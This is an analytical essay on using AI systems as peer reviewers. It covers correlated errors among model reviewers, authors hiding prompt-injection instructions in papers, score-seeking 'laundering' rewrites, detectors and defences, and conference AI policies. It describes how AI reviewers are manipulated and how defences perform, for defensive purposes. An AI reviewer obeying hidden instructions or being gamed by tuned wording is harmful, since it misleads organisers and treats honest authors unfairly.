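When many decision-makers rely on the same system, they share its mistakes. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that this can do harm even if the system is more accurate than the people it replaces. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own evaluator or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate who is still available. If the errors in the rankings meet two conditions, there is always an algorithm that is more accurate than the evaluators and that both firms will rationally adopt, even though both would do better if neither used it.

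In a simplified, invented case, a large pool contains one outstanding candidate, and the rest are equally ordinary. Each firm's own evaluator ranks the outstanding candidate first 60% of the time. The algorithm ranks that candidate first 70% of the time and second 10% of the time. If two firms use separate evaluators, they miss the candidate only when both evaluators fail, so one of them hires the candidate 84% of the time (1 − 0.4²). If both use the algorithm, one of them hires the candidate only 80% of the time. Yet neither firm gains by returning to its own evaluator while the other keeps the algorithm, because its chance of getting the candidate would drop from 40% to 39%.

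Baumann and colleagues cite this theorem against AI reviewers, but it applies better to competing journals than to a panel of reviewers at one conference. If a journal wrongly rejects a good paper, the author can try another, but this second chance helps less when both journals use the same AI reviewer. A single conference uses its reviews to make one decision, and nobody competes for the paper.

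The theorem also shows that a loss can happen, but not how often or how large it would be. The loss in the example is only four percentage points. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the damage in a related hiring market and concludes that the risk to overall welfare does not seem grave.

### What four reviewers are worth

For a panel, the question is how well the reviewers' errors cancel out. If n reviewers make errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, their average score is as reliable as that of this many independent reviewers:

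n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applies this formula to panels of LLMs. Baumann and colleagues found a score correlation of 0.18 between human reviewers at ICLR and 0.49 between GPT-5.1 and Claude. If the reviewers' errors were correlated to the same degree, four human reviewers would be equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones (4 / (1 + 3 × 0.18)), and four AI reviewers to about 1.6 (4 / (1 + 3 × 0.49)). At a correlation of 0.49, even an unlimited number of AI reviewers would be equivalent to only about two independent ones (1 / 0.49).

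But they are correlations between scores, and scores also agree because reviewers see the same real quality. Two perfect reviewers would always give the same score, and the formula would count them as one, although they make no errors at all. If s is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real quality, then:

score correlation = s + (1 − s) × error correlation

The answer depends heavily on s, which nobody knows for these reviewers:

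| Reviewers | Score correlation | Assumed s | Error correlation | Four are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.18 | 0 | 0.18 | 2.6 |
| Human | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0 | 4.0 |
| AI | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 1.6 |
| AI | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 1.9 |
| AI | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0 | 4.0 |

The 0.17 figure is the earlier estimate of how much the two models would agree if they shared only what human reviewers agree on, and it may be too low.

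*The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) estimates that paper quality explains 38% to 58% of the variation in human reviewers' ICLR scores from 2017 to 2025. The true share is probably lower, because the scores were recorded after reviewers had discussed the papers and the method treats any agreement as a sign of quality. The figure of 2.6 would hold only if the share were zero, which is still unlikely.

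A panel's reliability also depends on how large each reviewer's errors are, as well as on how independent the reviewers are. Four AI reviewers equivalent to 1.6 independent ones would be as reliable as four people equivalent to 2.6 if the variance of a single AI reviewer's error were about 62% of a person's, but nobody has measured that ratio.

Outside peer review, Kohli tested nine models on whether one sentence follows from another, taking the majority answer of 100 people as correct. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models worth about 2.2 independent votes. By a rougher estimate, panels of ten people were worth between four and six independent votes. Judging a paper is a very different task, but the result makes it plausible that AI reviewers share many errors.

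### Human reviewers are inconsistent too

Defenders of AI reviewing can point out that human review is inconsistent, biased and open to manipulation. The best evidence of inconsistency comes from two experiments at NeurIPS. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the second, from 2021. The organisers duplicated a random 10% of submissions and gave the copies to separate committees, which did not know about the experiment.

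The committees reached different decisions on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%. Random decisions with the same acceptance rate would have differed on 35.1%. When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it 50.6% of the time. The overall disagreement rate is lower because the committees agreed on most rejections. The 23.0% figure also counts as agreements 118 papers whose authors withdrew them after seeing the reviews. Excluding those papers raises the rate to 26.6%, while counting near misses as agreements lowers it from 23.0% to 16.0%. In the first experiment, in 2014, the committees disagreed on 25.9% of 166 papers.

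Huang estimates that two committees would have disagreed on 20% to 25% of ICLR papers between 2017 and 2025. The rate showed no robust trend, so human review may not have become more arbitrary as the conference grew.

Human reviewers also share biases. *Prestige over merit* (2025) cites evidence that signs of an author's institution, gender and race can influence reviews. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers have formed collusion rings to support one another's papers. AI reviewers don't trade favours, but they may have the same biases. *Justice in Judgment* (2025) summarises studies in which LLM reviewers favoured elite institutions and well-known authors. Hiding the authors' names reduces this problem for both people and models.

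A single AI reviewer would probably be more consistent than two human committees, but it can still repeat the same errors. Consistency also makes it easier for an author to find wording that the reviewer rates higher.

### Scattered and shared errors

Baumann and colleagues reply that human reviewers with different expertise make different errors, which partly cancel when a conference combines their reviews, whereas AI reviewers share errors, which add up. They apply the same reasoning to gaming, since one rewriting strategy can raise scores across models, while a trick that works on one person does not transfer to the next.

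Averaging reviews reduces random noise, but four reviewers are too few to remove it. Averaging four independent errors only halves their typical size, and the NeurIPS results show how much arbitrariness remains. Averaging also doesn't remove a bias that the reviewers share, such as a preference for famous institutions.

The claim that tricks don't transfer between people is untested. In the blind comparison by Zhao and colleagues, all three judges preferred the revised version in 48% of pairs, compared with the 12.5% expected by chance. This shows that rewriting can move several people in the same direction, though not necessarily through a trick, since the revisions may have made the papers better. The claim that one strategy works across models has better support, although the gains usually shrink when the reviewing model changes.

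The researchers also argue that nobody can show AI to be less biased, because there is no ground truth for the quality of a paper. The same problem affects their own reply, since nobody can measure how far human or AI errors correlate without a true value to compare the scores with. Planted errors provide a ground truth, but only for part of what a reviewer judges.

The case for human reviewers therefore depends on how large their errors are and how much those errors overlap, and neither has been measured. It is strongest when the alternative is one model reviewing every paper at a conference, because an author who finds a weakness in that model can exploit it with every submission.

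### Whether better models would help

Another objection is that AI reviewers will improve. Baumann and colleagues answer that future progress does not justify using systems that fail today, and that some people may not have access to the best models. These are good reasons to wait, but they don't show that the weakness will last.

More accurate LLM judges don't necessarily make more independent errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), LLMs chose the better of two answers. Ten judges, made by giving each of five small models with downloadable weights two sets of instructions, had an average error correlation of 0.21. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors correlated at 0.56, which made the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was still right 93% of the time, compared with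 about 60% for the ten smaller judges on the same questions, though nobody was trying to exploit their shared errors.

In the formal model, a better AI reviewer is harder to game only if its error varies less between versions of a paper that experts would rate alike. It could become more accurate on average and still badly overrate a few versions, which authors could find. Authors also benefit from better models, since GPT-5.4 laundered papers more effectively than GPT-5.1.

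Hullman's argument implies that some room for gaming will always remain, but the amount matters. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, rewording stopped helping once a paper's main weakness was a missing experiment. If rewording stops helping sooner with future reviewers, doing the missing work could become the easiest way for an author to get a higher score.

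## Defences, checks before use, and venue rules

Researchers have tested several defences for AI reviewers, but most of them detect hidden instructions. Laundering rewords the visible text, so it leaves no hidden instructions to detect. Of the defences below, only Kaneko's method, which paraphrases the text again before review, has published results against rewording.

### Looking for hidden instructions

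Some authors have put instructions to AI reviewers into their papers as text that software can read but people can't see. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) extracts a paper's text and searches it for passages that resemble known instructions to an LLM. It then runs character-recognition software on an image of the part of the page where each passage should be. Words that appear in the extracted text but not in the image are probably hidden. A security paper that discusses such instructions in visible text should therefore not set off an alarm.

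The program found the hidden instruction in all 26 documents Murray prepared. It raised three false alarms in 3,257 papers accepted by ICML in 2025. At that rate, the 19,525 submissions to ICLR 2026 would have produced about 18 false alarms, few enough to check by hand. But the program looks for hidden text only where the wording is suspicious, so an unusually phrased instruction might get through.

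*CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) describes a detector that uses both the text and the internal structure of a PDF. The researchers tested it on 973 pairs of files, each pair made from the same document, with a hidden instruction in one file and a harmless change in the other. The detector classified 95.9% of the files correctly. The files were computer-generated single pages, such as handouts, memos and invoices, and the researchers say the results do not show broad real-world robustness. One of their comparison models got a perfect score from the text alone but failed their checks for shortcuts, so it had probably learned quirks of how they made the files.

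*Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?* (Zhao, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks scientific papers for hidden instructions. It splits a paper into passages and figures, finds those most similar to a stored collection of known attacks, and uses an LLM to judge whether each match is a real instruction. It caught 92.9% of the manipulated papers with no false alarms, even though half of the attacks were of kinds not in the collection. It also found the hidden instructions in all 17 real preprints the team tried, but with so few cases the true detection rate could be as low as about 80%.

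Asking an LLM whether a paper contained manipulation was much less reliable. In the main test, the LLM flagged every clean paper as manipulated. On the real preprints, it raised no false alarms but found only 11 of the 17 instructions.

The same team also raised AI scores by altering figures in ways people cannot see. Murray's comparison would miss these changes because the figures contain no hidden text. The team's own search caught about 90% of the altered figures.

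None of these detectors would flag a laundered paper, because software and people get the same text from the reworded abstract and it contains no instruction. A better detector would not easily solve this, because, as Yang and colleagues point out, the same edit can be a fair clarification in one paper and an exaggeration in another. The difference is whether the wording matches the science, so a program that examines only the wording cannot tell them apart.

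### Changing how the AI reviews

Another approach is to make the reviewer itself harder to influence. *RubricReviewer* (2026) describes a system that answers many narrow questions about a paper, supporting each answer with the paper's content, instead of going straight to an overall judgement. Inserting an instruction to recommend acceptance raised the system's average rating by only 0.02 points, compared with 0.10 to 1.03 for other systems. The test used only one instruction, and a reviewer that ignores instructions may still be influenced by persuasive wording.

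Fixed questions could also help against rewording, since rewording a paper doesn't change how many datasets it has. But splitting the score into criteria is not enough. In the case study by Yang and colleagues, the reworded paper's soundness, presentation and contribution scores all rose from 2 to 3 out of 4. Yang and colleagues suggest that an AI reviewer should judge the methods, experiments and results before the writing and independently of it, but they have not tested this design.

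A common suggestion is to review papers with several different models. Jiang and colleagues had three models score papers against fixed criteria and combined the scores into one, but the panel still accepted many invented papers. None of the studies discussed here tested whether a mixed panel resists rewording. Kaneko's results allow a rough estimate, because part of the gain from rewording carried over to models the search had not used. If an author tuned an abstract against one of three models, the panel's average would keep about half to three quarters of the gain. The author could also tune it against all three, which Li, Zhang and colleagues expect would make the gains carry over better.

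Kaneko's defence paraphrases the abstract again before the AI reviewer sees it, to try to disrupt the wording the search had found. This removed part of the gain. A conference would not know which passages an author had tuned, so Kaneko also tried paraphrasing one to ten randomly chosen paragraphs outside the abstract. That helped less, though the effect grew with the number of paragraphs. He shows these results only in a graph, without exact figures.

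Paraphrasing also has a drawback for honest authors, because the AI would review text they did not write. A paraphrase could introduce an error or drop a qualification, and Kaneko does not report how often this happens. An author who knew about the defence could search for wording that keeps its advantage after paraphrasing.

Kaneko also found a possible warning sign. As the score gain grew, the AI reviews became slightly less predictable to a language model. He measured this by comparing reviews of the tuned paper with reviews of the original, but a conference has only the tuned version.

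Checking a paper's claims is a more direct way to catch invented results. Teo and colleagues built a reviewer that looks for contradictions within a paper, but it found far fewer of the real errors in withdrawn papers than of the planted ones. In another of their tests, reviews caught an inserted manipulation in only 8 of 50 cases. Software can look up references, as ICLR's did, but that catches only invented sources. Comparing a paper with its code and raw data could expose an ablation that nobody ran. None of these studies measured how much such checks reduce the gain from a laundered paper, and the checks would not affect a rewrite whose claims are all true.

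| Defence | Tested on | What remained | False alarms | Result against open rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page image against text (Murray) | 26 documents with hidden instructions | None missed | 3 in 3,257 papers | None, detects hidden text only |
| File structure and text (Thienpreecha and Subramanian) | 973 pairs of generated pages | 4.1% of files misclassified, including false alarms | Included in the 4.1% | None, detects hidden text only |
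| Search for known attacks (Zhao, Khan and colleagues) | Papers with inserted instructions | 7.1% missed | None | None, looks for known attacks |
| Fixed questions (*RubricReviewer*) | One inserted instruction | +0.02 points | Does not flag papers | None |
| Second paraphrase (Kaneko) | Tuned abstracts | Part of the gain, no exact figure | Does not flag papers, but alters honest ones | Partial reduction |

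### Three requirements before deployment

Baumann and colleagues set three requirements for any AI system that a conference uses at scale in peer review. Before deployment, the organisers should have people try to manipulate the system with hidden instructions and with the kind of one-pass rewrite used in laundering. They should know how accurate it is and show that its false-alarm rate is acceptable. They should publish the system's instructions, the model version and how the system fits into the review process.

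Most existing defences don't meet the requirement to test for manipulation, because a system can pass every test that uses hidden instructions and still give a paper a higher score when its abstract is reworded. Baumann and colleagues say that a system that is trivial to game should not influence acceptance, but they don't say how large a gain is tolerable.

They give no limit for false alarms either. They call current rates unacceptable and cite one as high as 35%, though some newer systems had much lower rates in the tests with planted errors. The right limit depends on the use. An author checking a draft can easily ignore a wrong complaint, but one shown to a reviewer could get the paper rejected. Baumann and colleagues accept the use of AI to check drafts and want higher precision when reviewers see the output. They also think AI suits jobs whose results are easy to check, such as finding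 formatting errors or invented references.

Publishing the instructions and model version would let outsiders look for biases and repeat the organisers' tests, but it would also let authors practise on a copy of the reviewer. AAAI kept its prompts secret in 2026, which fails the requirement to publish them but makes practice harder. Kaneko concludes that secrecy reduces gaming but doesn't prevent it, because wording tuned on one model keeps some of its advantage on others.

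A conference should therefore test its AI reviewer for manipulation as if authors knew everything about it, because instructions leak and authors can guess which models are likely. If the reviewer fails, keeping its instructions secret only hides the weakness. If it passes, publishing them does little harm. For a reviewer that passes only when authors don't know its instructions, the organisers could give independent auditors full access before the deadline, publish the instructions after the decisions, and then change the model for the next round. Authors would still learn something from each release, and the public could not check the system while it was in use.

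### A test that a conference could run

A useful test would include a second review of unchanged papers, a neutral rewrite and blind human ratings, all of which the laundering experiment lacked. The organisers could start with 100 randomly chosen recent papers that are unlikely to be in the AI reviewer's training data. Yang and colleagues have released a collection of more than 500 recent preprints for this purpose, with software that can add newer ones.

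Each paper would go through the AI reviewer in four forms:

- **The original.** This gives the starting score.
- **The original again.** The file goes through the same conversion as the rewrites, so any change comes from chance or formatting.
- **A neutral edit.** A model tidies the prose without seeing a review or aiming for a score. The extra gain over the second review is the effect of ordinary polishing.
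- **A score-seeking rewrite.** A model sees the AI reviews and tries to raise the score. The extra gain over the neutral edit is the effect of aiming at the reviewer.

The original paper, the neutral edit and the score-seeking rewrite would each need several new reviews that the rewriting model had no access to. Experts would then score the three versions without knowing which one they had, and no expert would see two versions of the same paper. Their scores would show how much of the gain in AI scores reflects an improvement that people also recognise.

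The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Version | Average AI score | Average expert score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.00 | 4.60 |
| Original, reviewed again | 5.05 | – |
| Neutral edit | 5.25 | 4.65 |
| Score-seeking rewrite | 5.95 | 4.75 |

In this example, chance or formatting accounts for 0.05 points, polishing for 0.20 and aiming at the reviewer for 0.70. The AI scores the rewrite 0.90 points above its second score for the original, but the experts' score rises by only 0.15. The experts' scores therefore don't support about 0.75 points of the AI's gain. This subtraction assumes that a point means the same on both scales. If the AI's scores vary less than the experts' scores, the organisers should first divide each gain by the typical spread of that reviewer's scores.

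Human ratings are noisy, so the test needs many of them. Suppose three experts rate each version of a paper, and their ratings of the same version have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With 100 papers, the standard error of the average gain in expert ratings is 1.5 × √(2/3) / √100, or about 0.12 points. The 0.15-point gain in expert ratings could then easily be chance, but the 0.75-point gap could not. Three versions of each paper would require 900 ratings, about 1% of the number of reviews ICLR collected for 2026.

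Someone would also have to compare every rewrite with its original and mark claims that the research does not support. The organisers could then remove those claims and have the AI score the paper again. The drop in score would show how much of the gain came from invented claims, a question the laundering experiment left open. This check takes judgement even when the system is instructed not to change the science. When Yang and colleagues had three people check 30 of their revised papers, the three agreed about 83% of the time on whether the content had stayed the same.

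The organisers should choose the pass mark before they see any results. They should include rewrites made over many rounds of feedback, since these raise scores much more than a single rewrite, and repeat the test whenever they change the model. Passing would show only that the reviewer resisted the rewrites they tried, and better rewriting models could still fool it.

### Rules for authors and reviewers

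Large AI conferences disagree about how far reviewers may rely on AI. The rules below for 2025 and 2026 come from summaries by Li, Zhang and colleagues and by Baumann and colleagues:

| Conference | Rule on AI in reviewing |
|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 | Reviewers may not share submissions with an LLM, but may use one for background knowledge or to polish their language |
| ICLR 2026 | Reviewers may use LLMs, but must disclose it and answer for the content |
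| CVPR 2026 (computer vision) | Reviewers may not write reviews with an LLM, even one that runs on their own computer |
| AAAI 2026 | The conference itself supplied AI reviews and summaries of reviewers' discussions |
| ICML 2026 | Depending on the paper, reviewers could use LLMs for understanding and polishing, or not at all |

NeurIPS has since allowed some volunteer reviewers to use LLMs in its 2026 experiment. Reviewers are divided. Baumann and colleagues cite a survey in which 56% of ICLR 2025 reviewers did not support official AI-generated reviews.

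The rules for authors are more alike. ICML 2026 let authors use LLMs to help with writing and research, but banned hidden instructions to AI reviewers and rejected without review any paper that contained them. CVPR 2026 treats such instructions as an ethics violation that can lead to rejection.

AI-assisted rewriting usually breaks no rule because conferences hold authors responsible for a paper's content but let them choose the wording. An author who asks an LLM for a more persuasive abstract is doing what authors have long done by hand. A ban on writing to please an AI reviewer would be hard to enforce because an author could write the same sentence without that aim.

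Invented results do break the rules, whether a person or a model wrote them. A made-up ablation is a false report of an experiment, even if the authors never noticed it. Investigators can test such a claim by asking for the code, logs or raw data. If a paper exaggerates what its evidence shows, a reviewer can object, but a conference would rarely treat the exaggeration as misconduct.

Wang and colleagues caution that a venue's adoption of a policy does not show that the policy deters anyone, does more good than harm or shares the burden fairly. They found much less evidence on how authors and reviewers adapt to new rules than on the rules themselves.

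### Enforcement at ICML 2026

ICML 2026 had two policies on AI reviewing, a strict one that banned it and a more permissive one. Authors and reviewers stated which they preferred, and the organisers matched papers with reviewers accordingly.

ICML distributed marked copies of the papers. If a reviewer gave a marked file to an LLM and used the output, the review could contain a recognisable trace. According to Baumann and colleagues, the conference flagged about 1% of all reviews for breaking the strict policy their reviewers had agreed to follow. It then rejected 497 of those reviewers' own papers, about 2% of all submissions.

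The rejections show that such a policy can be partly enforced, although Baumann and colleagues call it impossible to enforce. Losing a paper is also a serious penalty. But the method probably missed most violations. More than a fifth of the surveyed reviewers under the ban said they had used an LLM, while ICML flagged about 2% of the reviews under it, even assuming the ban covered only half of all reviews. The method can't detect, for example, a reviewer who describes a paper to an LLM in their own words, because the LLM never sees the marked file.

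This kind of enforcement also applies only to reviewers. It could discourage them from giving a laundered paper to an AI, but organisers cannot use it to detect that an author has laundered one.

### STOC 2027 and the video requirement

For 2027, STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, allows both authors and reviewers to use AI, but every submission needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors can submit at most five papers each, and the submissions are public and carry the authors' names.

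The video gives reviewers some evidence of whether an author understands the paper. An author might struggle to explain a theorem that a rewriting model had invented, though a well-rehearsed script could hide this. Public submissions also put an author's reputation at risk if the work turns out to be false. But the video offers little protection against an author who did the research and then tuned the abstract for an AI reviewer, because that author can still explain the work.
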